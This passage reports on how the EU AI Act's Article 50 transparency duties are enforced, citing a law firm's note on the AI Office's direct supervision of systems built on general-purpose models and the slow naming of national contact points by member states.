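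National authorities enforce much of Article 50, with the same maximum fines as for the high-risk duties. The law firm Goodwin notes in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* that the 2026 amendment gave the AI Office direct supervision of systems built on general-purpose models, which would include a chatbot such as ChatGPT whose maker also provides the model. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for supervision, although the deadline was August 2025.
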